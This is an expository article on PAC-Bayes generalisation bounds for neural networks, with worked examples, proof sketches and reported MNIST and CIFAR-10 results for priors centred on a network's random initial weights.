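# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds and a neural network's initialisation as a prior

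## Generalisation, random starting weights and the PAC-Bayes theorem

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on how often a trained model will make mistakes on new data. Each bound combines the model's error on its training data with a penalty for how far training has moved it from a "prior", a probability distribution over models that must be chosen without using those data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds soon afterwards. For neural networks, the prior is usually placed on or around the random starting weights, so the bounds relate a network's error on new data to how far its weights have moved during training.

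### Errors, layers and random starting weights

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses CIFAR-10 as its running example, an image classification dataset of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. A classifier is any rule that assigns a class to every possible picture. The theory assumes that all examples, old and new, are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the expected share of new examples it gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. Because the distribution is unknown, practitioners can't compute the true error, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training.

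A neural network is a classifier that works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function (often max(x, 0)) to each sum. The results pass from the early layers, near the input picture, to the deeper layers, near the answer. The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights, or parameters. For a fixed network design, the weights completely determine the classifier, and training searches for good weights.

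The search starts from random weights, each drawn from a simple distribution around zero. This is the initial distribution, and the values drawn are the initial weights. They are random because if all the units in a layer started out identical, they would receive identical corrections and stay identical. Gradient descent then measures a smooth stand-in for the number of mistakes, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, does this with a small random batch of examples at each step.

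### Why counting parameters fails

Classical generalisation theory is about the whole class of classifiers that a learning method could return. If the class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, a good fit is unlikely to be luck, and the training error is a fair guide to the true error. Standard measures of flexibility, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, grow with the number of weights in a network. The resulting bounds become vacuous even for small networks, meaning that they are no better than what we know without any data, such as an error rate of at most 100%. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) report in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that 72 units in the first layer are enough to make such a bound vacuous on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training.

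Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard networks can fit random labels, which makes it hard to hope that a better measure of flexibility would rescue the approach. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with random ones and trained as before, without retuning. One network had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training picture. Trained on the real labels, with the usual aids against overfitting switched off, it reached zero training error and got 14% of test pictures wrong. Trained on random labels, it also reached zero training error, but its test error was 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. When only some of the labels were random, the network still fitted them all, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

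The two networks have the same design, number of weights and training error, so a bound that depends only on those things must cover both and allow for a gap of 90 percentage points. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure, has the same problem. It measures roughly how well the members of a class can match random labels, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be at its trivial maximum for these networks. Restricting the class to the networks SGD can reach does not help much. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, SGD would have failed to fit the random labels if that class were small, but it fitted them.

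The particular weights each network ended up with could tell the two apart. Using them requires a penalty that varies between members of the class, which PAC-Bayes bounds supply. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) even claims that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because bounds of this kind had existed for decades. The practical contrast between VC and PAC-Bayes bounds, at least, has held up. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) lists VC bounds for deep networks as neither computable nor informative, and PAC-Bayes bounds as both, though only for models that fit the framework's requirements.

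### A weighted list of hypotheses

The theorem is easiest to build from the bottom. Start with a single classifier h (a "hypothesis", in the jargon) that somebody chose before seeing any data. Write ê(h) for its training error on m examples and e(h) for its true error. Each example is then like the toss of a coin that comes up "mistake" with probability e(h), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of mistakes can stray below that probability. For any small δ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

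e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039 (logarithms are natural throughout). This is why the error on a test set is a good estimate of the true error. The bound does not apply to a trained network's error on its own training examples, because training uses those examples to choose h, and the low training error may be due to luck.

The remedy is to make the statement hold for every candidate at once. Suppose that there are finitely many candidates, or at least that one can list them. Give each a weight P(h) ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1, and allow the inequality for h to fail with probability δP(h) instead of δ. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), and that sum is δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h on the list,

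e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Now h can depend on the data in any way, but the bound has a new term, log(1/P(h)), which is larger for hypotheses with smaller weights.

If all M candidates get the same weight, the penalty is log M and the bound reduces to the ordinary textbook one, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best observed error of 26%, where the bound at δ = 0.05 is 32.2%, which is useful. The paper's second example is a small network that sorts greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels into two classes, with 100 hidden units and every weight either +1 or −1. It has 1,000,100 weights, and so 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible settings. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, the upper bound on the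 true error is about 5.9, or 590%. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetical slip, but the bound is uninformative either way.) A hundred times as many examples would lower the bound to 59%, which is still above the 50% error rate of random guessing.

With equal weights, the penalty therefore amounts to a count of parameters. Unequal weights can give a much tighter bound. If one of the 100 classifiers gets half of the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the added term for the favoured classifier falls from 0.062 to 0.043. For each of the others it rises only to 0.064, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the weight. In this example, a wrong guess about which classifier will do well therefore loosens the bound only slightly.

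### From one hypothesis to a distribution

This still does not cover real networks, whose weights vary continuously. Under any continuous distribution, each exact setting of the weights has probability zero, so log(1/P(h)) is infinite. Instead of a single network, we can choose a distribution Q over networks after training, called the posterior, and make each prediction with a network drawn afresh from Q. This gives a stochastic network, whose training error ê(Q) and true error e(Q) are the averages of ê(h) and e(h) over h drawn from Q.

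The penalty becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of log( Q(h)/P(h) ).

For continuous distributions, Q(h) and P(h) are densities. The divergence is zero when Q equals P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q gives weight to something that P rules out. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). If Q puts all its weight on one h from a list, the divergence is log(1/P(h)), the same term that appears in the union bound over that list. Van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) therefore describes the construction as a continuous version of the union bound.

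Spreading Q out lowers the penalty. For example, a prior might give equal weight to a million networks, 10,000 of which fit the data well. The penalty is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, if Q puts all its weight on one of those 10,000, but only log 100, or 4.6 nats, if Q is spread evenly over all of them. A solution with many equally good neighbours therefore gets a smaller penalty than an isolated one, even if the two make the same predictions on the training set.

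### The theorem in three forms

Dziugaite and Roy use a version of McAllester's theorem that John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved in 2001. Fix a prior P, a number of examples m and a δ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( ê(Q) ‖ e(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ) ) / (m − 1).

The small kl on the left is the same divergence applied to two biased coins, one with the training error as its chance of a mistake and the other with the true error:

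kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The quantity kl(q‖p) measures how surprising an observed error rate of q would be if the true rate were p. If c is the value of the bound's right-hand side, the upper limit on the true error is the largest p for which kl(ê(Q)‖p) is at most c. There is no simple formula for that p in general, but a computer can find it quickly.

A looser version avoids the search. Since 2(q − p)² never exceeds kl(q‖p), the theorem implies

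e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ).

This square-root relaxation is easier to differentiate, which helps when minimising the bound by gradient descent, but it is much looser when the training error is close to zero. At zero training error, the kl form limits the true error to 1 − exp(−c), which is roughly c when c is small, whereas the relaxation limits it to √(c/2). If c is 0.02, the limits are about 2% and 10%. This difference matters for large networks because they usually fit their training data almost perfectly.

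Olivier Catoni's form is linear in the divergence. For any number λ > 0 that one fixes in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + λ/(8m) + ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) ) / λ.

Its attraction is that one can write down the best possible Q. It is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior weight of each network by a factor that shrinks with its training error:

Q(h) is proportional to P(h) · exp(−λ ê(h)).

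The parameter λ sets how much weight the data get against the prior. When λ is close to zero, the Gibbs posterior is nearly the prior. As λ grows, the posterior concentrates on the networks with the lowest training error among those in the support of P. The ideal λ depends on Q, so one cannot simply optimise it after seeing the data. Alquier shows the usual solution, which is to try a finite grid of values and add a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of the grid's size.

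Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. There are two classifiers with a prior weight of one half each, and 500 examples. One classifier makes no training errors, and the other is wrong half the time. Take δ = 0.05 and λ = 100. The Gibbs posterior multiplies the weight of the bad classifier by exp(−50), so Q is all but certain to pick the good one, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Catoni's bound is then 0 + 100/4000 + (0.69 + 3.00)/100, which comes to 0.062. The other forms, applied to the same Q, give these figures:

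| Form of the bound | Limit on the true error |
|---|---|
| Weighted union bound (single hypothesis) | 6.1% |
| Langford–Seeger, solved for the true error | 2.0% |
| Square-root relaxation | 10.0% |
| Catoni, with λ = 100 | 6.2% |

All four bounds are far below 25%, the average training error of a random draw from the prior.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof has two parts, and it is worth following because it shows where the conditions come from. The first is a "change of measure", a way to turn an average over Q, which depends on the data, into an average over P, which does not. For any function f of the network,

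(average of f over Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log( average of exp(f) over P ).

This follows from writing the average over P as an average over Q weighted by P(h)/Q(h), and then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm.

The second part is a concentration inequality, which for Catoni's form is again Hoeffding's. Let f(h) = λ(e(h) − ê(h)), which is λ times the amount by which the training error underestimates the true error of h. For any fixed h, the average of exp(f(h)) over random draws of the training set is at most exp(λ²/(8m)). The same limit holds after averaging over h from P. Because P does not depend on the training set, the order of the two averages does not matter, so the average of exp(f) over P has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/(8m)). By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ.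 So, with probability at least 1 − δ, its logarithm is at most λ²/(8m) + log(1/δ). Substituting this into the change of measure and dividing by λ gives Catoni's bound.

The Langford–Seeger form is proved the same way, with f(h) = m · kl(ê(h)‖e(h)) and an extra convexity step that moves the average over Q inside the kl. Andreas Maurer showed in 2004 that, for this f, the average of exp(f) is at most 2√m with eight or more examples, and *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) relies on his result. The right-hand side becomes (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ))/m, which is slightly better than the version above. In the example of the two classifiers, this lowers the 2.0% to 1.5%.

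### What has to come before the data

The order of the clauses in the theorem matters. P is fixed first, then the data are drawn at random, and the bound then holds for every Q at once. Picard-Weibel and colleagues include this last requirement in their definition of a PAC-Bayes bound. The only random quantity the proof has to control is an average over P, which does not involve Q, so if the draw of the data keeps that average within its limit, the bound holds for all posteriors. The same guarantee therefore applies whether Q comes from SGD, a Gibbs formula, direct minimisation of the bound, or choosing the best of twenty attempts.

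The prior P, however, must not depend on the training set. Suppose we trained a network on the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and then used the trained network as the prior. With Q equal to P, the divergence would be zero, and so would the training error. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula would then limit the true error to 0.03%, although the network is wrong 90% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the step in its proof that exchanges the two averages fails when P depends on the training set. Milder forms of the same mistake, such as adjusting the variance of P until the bound looks good, also need a correction, usually another union bound over the values that one might have picked.

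The PAC-Bayes theorem does not require P to represent anyone's beliefs. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses how plausible each hypothesis is before the data arrive, and Bayes' rule determines the posterior. Simeone and Romano (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that the validity of this posterior depends on how well the prior and the likelihood match the process that generated the data. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds even for a poorly chosen prior, but the divergence is then large and the bound weak. Wilson says of the version for a list of hypotheses that the prior need not contain the true hypothesis and the training method need not use the prior.

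The name is not a pure accident, though. If the error that the Gibbs posterior averages is the negative log-likelihood, and λ equals the number of examples, then the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. (The log-likelihood has no upper limit, so the bounds above, which are for error rates between 0 and 1, do not carry over to it without extra work.)

### Gaussians around the starting weights

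To use the theorem on a network one needs a P and a Q whose divergence is easy to compute, and Gaussian distributions are the standard choice. Let P be a Gaussian centred on some weights w₀, with the same variance σ² for every weight and no correlations, and let Q be the same Gaussian moved to the trained weights w. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²),

the squared Euclidean distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance. The derivation takes two lines. At a point v, the logarithm of the ratio of the densities is (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2σ²). When v comes from Q, the first squared distance averages ‖w − w₀‖² + dσ², where d is the number of weights, and the second averages dσ². The terms with d cancel.

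If w₀ is the set of initial weights, the penalty depends on the distance from initialisation. The theorem permits this choice of w₀ because the program draws the initial weights without using the data. Dziugaite and Roy made the same choice when they obtained their bounds for networks on MNIST.

As an example, a toy network has two weights that start at (0.5, −0.2) and end at (0.9, 0.1). They move by 0.4 and 0.3, so the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With σ = 0.1, the divergence is 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 nats. If there are 1,000 training examples, δ is 0.05, and the stochastic network gets 5% of the training examples wrong, the right-hand side of the theorem is (12.5 + 9.9)/999, or 0.0224. The square-root relaxation then limits the true error to 5% + 10.6% = 15.6%, and the kl form limits it to 11.0%. If the prior were centred on zero, the penalty would include the starting values, so the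 squared distance would be 0.82 and the divergence 41 nats. The kl form would then limit the true error to 15.0%.

Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the divergence to 3.1 nats, and the kl form would give a bound of 9.3% if the training error stayed at 5%. But it also doubles the noise that Q adds to the weights, so the stochastic network's training error may well go up. The trained network's tolerance to this noise therefore matters as much to the bound as the distance its weights have moved from initialisation.

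The size of the network still affects the divergence, even though d cancels from the formula. If each of a million weights moves by 0.01, the squared distance is 100, and at σ = 0.1 the divergence is 5,000 nats. The cancellation also depends on the equal variances. If Q has a standard deviation of s and P one of σ, the formula gains the term (d/2)(s²/σ² + log(σ²/s²) − 1). When s is half of σ, this term is 0.32 nats per weight, or about 318,000 nats for a million weights, even if none of them has moved. With 50,000 training examples, this term alone makes the bound vacuous.

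## The view that the initial weights are the centre of the prior

A Gaussian prior over a network's weights can be centred at the origin, which seems neutral because it favours neither positive nor negative values. It can also be centred at w₀, the particular random values from which training started.

### Why the centre may be random

The theorem requires the prior P to be fixed before the data are seen. According to Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, the initial weights w₀ can be the centre of P even though they are random and differ from run to run, because the prior only has to be "data-free" and the randomness in w₀ comes from outside the training process.

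The prior can be centred on the initial weights w₀ because the program draws them independently of the training examples. Once w₀ is drawn, a Gaussian centred on it is a fixed distribution, and the training examples are still independent draws from their source. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ for each possible value of w₀, so the failure probability averaged over all values is also at most δ. This holds even if the training examples were collected before the program drew the weights.

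The choice of w₀ can accidentally come to depend on the data, for example if we train from twenty random seeds and report only the best bound. A union bound over the seeds corrects for this by adding log 20, or 3.0 nats, to the penalty. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, make the same point about their search over training settings and prior variances. Even 42 million combinations would add no more than log(42,000,000)/30,000, or 0.0006, to the right-hand side of the theorem. No similarly small correction is available for weights already trained on the same examples, because there is no short list of alternatives to take the union over.

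The initial network doesn't have to be accurate. In experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on the ten MNIST digits, the untrained fully connected network at the centre of the prior misclassified 88% of the test images.

### Interchangeable hidden units

Dziugaite and Roy argue for centring the prior on w₀ rather than the origin because different weights can give exactly the same classifier. In a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. The units have 600! possible orders, so this permutation symmetry gives every trained network 600! copies in weight space that make identical predictions. Networks that use max(x, 0) also have a continuous symmetry, since multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged.

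A Gaussian prior centred on zero, with equal variances, gives the same density to every copy of a network made by permuting its hidden units. A posterior around the trained weights covers only one of these copies, which increases the divergence even though the choice of copy has no effect on predictions. Ideally we would measure the divergence between distributions over classifiers, which is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights, but nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic network.

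One could instead spread the posterior over the copies. Let S be a finite set of symmetries, and let Qˢ be the symmetrised posterior, which draws a network from Q and then applies a symmetry picked at random from S. Q and Qˢ have the same training error and the same true error. If P is unchanged by every symmetry in S, Dziugaite and Roy show that

KL(Qˢ‖P) = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Qˢ).

Symmetrising therefore never increases the penalty, and it reduces it by at most log |S|, where |S| is the number of symmetries. This limit holds because Q is one of the |S| equally weighted parts of Qˢ, so the density of Qˢ is at least Q/|S| everywhere and log(Q/Qˢ) is at most log |S|. Swapping one pair of units reduces the penalty by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a million symmetries reduce it by at most 13.8 nats. Substantially reducing a penalty of several thousand nats requires an exponentially large set,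 such as all 600! permutations, for which the limit is about 3,242 nats. However, Dziugaite and Roy found no useful way to calculate how much of the possible reduction Qˢ achieves with a set of that size.

The random initialisation w₀ gives each hidden unit its own incoming weights. If training adjusts those weights without reshuffling the units, the trained version of unit 17 will still be closer to the initial unit 17 than to any other. A prior centred on w₀ then favours the copy of the trained network that keeps the units in their original order, so Dziugaite and Roy don't need to average over the reordered copies. They acknowledge that this relies on an empirical assumption, as they don't expect SGD to reverse many of the symmetries that the random draw has broken. If SGD did reverse them, the bound would remain valid but would be loose.

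They report that centring the prior on w₀ led to "much better bounds" than centring it on zero. Symmetry may not be the whole reason. Their initial weights came from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. For a network with 600 hidden units on MNIST, the squared length of w₀ is then about 590. If the posterior mean stayed at w₀, the initial weights alone would contribute roughly 119,000 nats to the KL divergence from a zero-centred prior with variance 0.0025, where their optimisation started. An optimiser could avoid much of this by shrinking the weights that don't matter. Still, the figure is so much larger than log 600! that part of the advantage probably arises because, with a prior centred on w₀, random initial values that training leaves unchanged add nothing to the divergence.

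### Noisy weights before deep learning

Training a mean and a variance for each weight, with a KL divergence as the penalty, is older than PAC-Bayes bounds. Hinton and van Camp derived the method from a coding problem in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). A sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network and corrections for its errors, and wants the whole message to be short.

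Noise reduces the number of bits needed to send the weights, by what Hinton and van Camp call the "bits back" argument. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick exact weights w from the posterior Q, then encodes them with the prior P in a message of length −log P(w), leaving aside a constant for the precision. The receiver decodes the weights and the corrections, which together give all the correct outputs, and can then run the same learning algorithm, recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits are an extra message of length −log Q(w), up to the same constant. Subtracting it leaves log(Q(w)/P(w)), which on average is KL(Q‖P). A footnote adds that the sender can use the same method to communicate random initial weights with a net message length of zero bits. The footnote therefore already contains the idea that a random starting point should add nothing to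 the message length, although the prior in their experiments was not centred on those weights.

In their small test, a network with four hidden units and 521 weights learned to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 105 training cases. On 420 test cases, its squared error was 0.286 of the error from always guessing the average, compared with 0.967 without any penalty on the weights and 0.317 with the best ordinary weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights). They computed no generalisation bound, and their prior would not have been valid for one because they fitted it to the data. When they applied the full penalty from the start, the optimiser made all the weights equal and the network always predicted the average, a problem that recurred in later work. To avoid this, they began with a twentieth of the penalty and raised it in stages. However, the solution that always predicted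 the average still had the shortest total description, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of applying it.

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana used noisy weights to compute a PAC-Bayes bound. They trained a network with two hidden units, then found, for each weight separately, how much noise lowered the training accuracy by a fixed amount, such as 1% or 5%. They scaled these noise levels down by a common factor and used them as the standard deviations of the posterior. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero, which they chose "for convenience". With 100 examples of an artificial task and 200 of a real one, their bounds were nonvacuous and two to three orders of magnitude below the best conventional bound for neural networks.

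Testing weights one at a time does not work for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy point out that a single weight among hundreds of thousands often has a negligible effect on the training error, so its tolerance to noise is a poor guide to how much noise all the weights together can tolerate.

### Dziugaite and Roy's procedure

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the weight-by-weight test with gradient descent on the bound. They used MNIST as a two-class problem, with digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9 and m = 55,000 training images. They drew the initial weights w₀ at random and trained each network by SGD for 20 passes through the data, by which point it made almost no training errors.

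The trained weights were then the starting point for a second optimisation. The posterior Q is a Gaussian with a separate mean wᵢ and variance sᵢ for every weight, and the prior P is a Gaussian centred on w₀ with one variance λ for all of them. The divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ½ · ‖w − w₀‖²/λ + ½ · Σᵢ ( sᵢ/λ − 1 − log(sᵢ/λ) ).

This is the earlier Gaussian formula with a separate variance for each weight, and each term of the sum is zero when sᵢ equals λ. A weight that hardly matters can therefore return to its initial value and take on the full noise of the prior without adding anything to the total.

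The optimiser minimises the square-root form of the bound, with a smooth logistic loss in place of the number of mistakes. At every step it adds fresh noise to the weights, computes the gradient of the loss for the perturbed network, and adjusts the means, the variances and λ together. Dziugaite and Roy ran 200,000 steps for the networks with true labels. The bounds would have been looser if the means had been fixed at the SGD solution.

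They used a union bound so that the optimiser could choose λ. They allowed only the values λ = 0.1 · exp(−j/100) for positive whole numbers j, and gave the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability δ = 0.025; the shares add up to 1. λ varied continuously during optimisation, and they rounded it to an allowed value afterwards. At the starting variance of 0.0025, j is about 370 and the union bound adds around 12 nats, which is trivial beside a divergence of thousands.

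The last difficulty is that the training error of the stochastic network is an average over infinitely many networks, so nobody can compute it exactly. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from Q, measured their average training error, and used a Chernoff bound to get an upper limit on the exact average. The exact average exceeds this limit with probability at most 0.01, and the limit is only 0.001 to 0.002 above the measured value. Substituting the limit into the kl form gives a bound on the true error that holds with probability at least 0.965.

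### Binary MNIST results

These are the results that Dziugaite and Roy report for the stochastic networks. All but the last network had the true labels.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training error | Test error | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
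| 2 of 600 units | 832,000 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous (1.352) |

All the bounds for true labels are well below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, even though the largest network has 43 weights for every training picture. The bounds also grow slowly with network size. From the network with two layers of 300 units to the one with two layers of 1,200, the number of weights rises by a factor of seven, but the divergence rises by less than half.

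With random labels, the divergence is 39 times as large as for the same design with true labels. The square-root term alone is 1.352, before adding any training error. Inverting the kl gives a limit of about 99%, which is just as uninformative for a two-class problem. The penalty still differs between the two cases because, to fit random labels, the network had to move far from w₀, or to a place where it tolerates little noise, or both.

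It is worth recomputing the first row, because it shows where the 16.1% comes from. The divergence is 5,144 nats, and the terms for δ, m and the grid add about 27 more. Dividing by m − 1 gives

(5,144 + 27) / 54,999 ≈ 0.094 nats per example.

The upper limit is the largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.094. At p = 0.161,

0.028 · log(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 · log(0.972/0.839) ≈ −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094.

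The kl form therefore gives a bound of 16.1%. The square-root form would give 0.028 + √(0.094/2) ≈ 0.245, or 24.5%. Dziugaite and Roy trained with the square-root form but evaluated the final bound in the kl form, which lowered the bound by more than eight percentage points in this example.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much breaking the symmetry tightens the bound. If the penalty also included the full log 600! for singling out one order of the hidden units, it would rise to about 8,400 nats and the bound to about 21.7%.

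The posterior also stays close to the prior. The KL divergence of 5,144 nats, spread over 471,000 weights, averages about 0.011 nats per weight. Every weight contributes a non-negative amount, so only a few can contribute much. Moving a mean by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat, so at most 2.2% of the means can have moved that far. Reducing the noise on a weight to half the prior's standard deviation or less adds at least 0.32 nats, so at most 3.4% of the weights can have noise that small. Nearly all the weights of this classifier therefore have means within one prior standard deviation of their random initial values and noise not much smaller than the prior's, and the noisy network still classifies 96.6% of the test images correctly.

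This is the best evidence for w₀ as the centre, but it concerns the stochastic network after the second optimisation. The network that SGD produced has a test error of 1.8%, and the theorem does not bound that error. Dziugaite and Roy checked that the two networks are related. With true labels, the SGD solution was closer to the centre of the posterior than any of 10,000 random draws from it, measuring distance relative to the noise on each weight. With random labels, the second optimisation moved the weights a long way. They take the true-label result as support for their working hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only when a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them.

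The bounds are also far from tight. A simple bound from held-out images limits the error of the same stochastic networks to around 3%, roughly a fifth of the best PAC-Bayes bound.

### Better objectives with the same centre

Some of the looseness comes from training on the square-root form of the bound. Rivasplata and colleagues changed the objective but kept the prior centred on w₀. They had chosen this centre independently of Dziugaite and Roy, after a 2019 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer found that resetting many trained weights to their initial values hardly affected predictions.

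Their starting point is the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q < p, which is sharper than the one behind the square-root form whenever p is below a quarter. Write K for the right-hand side of the theorem, that is, the divergence plus the logarithmic term, divided by the number of examples. Solving the new inequality for the true error gives the quadratic bound

e(Q) ≤ ( √(ê(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2) )².

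With a training error of 2% and K = 0.002, this comes to 3.1%, close to the exact 3.0% and well below the 5.2% of the square-root form. They also tried an objective in which λ is a trade-off parameter, not the prior variance. Unlike the λ in Catoni's bound, this one needs no grid, because the inequality holds for all values between 0 and 2 at once.

Rivasplata and colleagues reported a bound of 2.3% on ten-class MNIST, with a test error of 1.4%. On binary MNIST they reported a bound of 2.2%, compared with Dziugaite and Roy's 20.1% for the same design. These figures would make the untrained prior almost as good as a test set, but they are hard to reconcile with later results. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, trained fully connected networks with layers of 600 units on ten-class MNIST, again centring the prior on the random initial weights. Their best bound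 was 31.6%, with a test error of 9.2% for the stochastic network. A small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position in the image, did better, with a bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%.

The 31.6% bound from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is the safer of the two figures for an untrained prior on this problem. With 50,000 examples, a bound of 2.3% requires a divergence below about 1,160 nats even if the network makes no training errors, and below about 100 nats if its training error is as high as its test error of 1.4%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a divergence of about 8,300 nats and a training error of 9.5% for their fully connected network. A third group has since obtained almost exactly the same bound as theirs.

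The third group is García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, who share one author with Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. They derived two new explicit bounds, one of which is

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + K + √(2 ê(Q) K).

For the first row of Dziugaite and Roy's results, where ê = 0.028 and K = 0.094, this gives 19.5%. The quadratic bound gives 24.1%, only slightly tighter than the 24.5% from the square-root form. The exact value is 16.1%.

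They also showed how to avoid explicit formulas. The exact bound q is the solution of kl(ê‖q) = K, and differentiating both sides gives the derivatives of q with respect to ê and K, which are all that gradient descent needs. According to García-Pérez and colleagues, a looser formula harms training because it weights the training error and the divergence wrongly, so the optimiser moves in the wrong direction. The optimiser also works with a smooth loss, while the bound of interest is on the error rate. They found that the smooth loss and the error rate were roughly proportional during training and corrected the gradient accordingly.

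On ten-class MNIST, these corrections lowered the bound from 42.5% to 34.5% for the quadratic objective and from 35.6% to 32.5% for the exact objective. Also tuning the weight of the divergence in each objective brought the bounds for all three objectives to 31.5%. This suggests that the choice of objective no longer limits the result, and that the remaining looseness comes from the prior, the restriction to Gaussians with independent weights, or both.

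With an untrained prior, minimising the bound also reduces accuracy. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' fully connected network had a test error of 1.5% with ordinary training, compared with 9.2% for the stochastic network. When they reduced the weight of the divergence in the training objective, the convolutional network's test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but its bound rose from 21.7% to 28.2%.

### CIFAR-10 and the newest bounds

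Colour pictures are much harder. García-Pérez and colleagues obtained error bounds of 73.8% to 75.8% on CIFAR-10 with three small convolutional networks, the smallest of which has 9,946 weights. They call these the first nonvacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. This is true only for priors that use no data, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 16.7% with a prior trained on 70% of the examples. The new bounds are below the 90% error of random guessing, but the stochastic networks get nearly 60% of their training pictures wrong, so they have little accuracy to certify.

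The method fails for larger networks. Any move away from w₀ that lowers the training error raises the divergence penalty by more, so the optimiser leaves the posterior equal to the prior. The divergence is then zero and the bound is vacuous. The same thing happened with Hinton and van Camp's network when they applied the full penalty from the start. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the divergence scales with the number of weights, which in a deep network is much larger than the number of dimensions the solution needs.

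They repeated some of their experiments with ten random seeds, and the bounds generally varied much less than the error rates of the untrained networks. For the exact objective on MNIST, two standard deviations came to 0.6 percentage points for the bound and 4.2 points for the untrained error. They infer that good solutions are spread fairly evenly through weight space, and that the penalty confines the search to a very small region around its starting point. If so, no particular draw of w₀ is special, and w₀ is a good centre because training began there.

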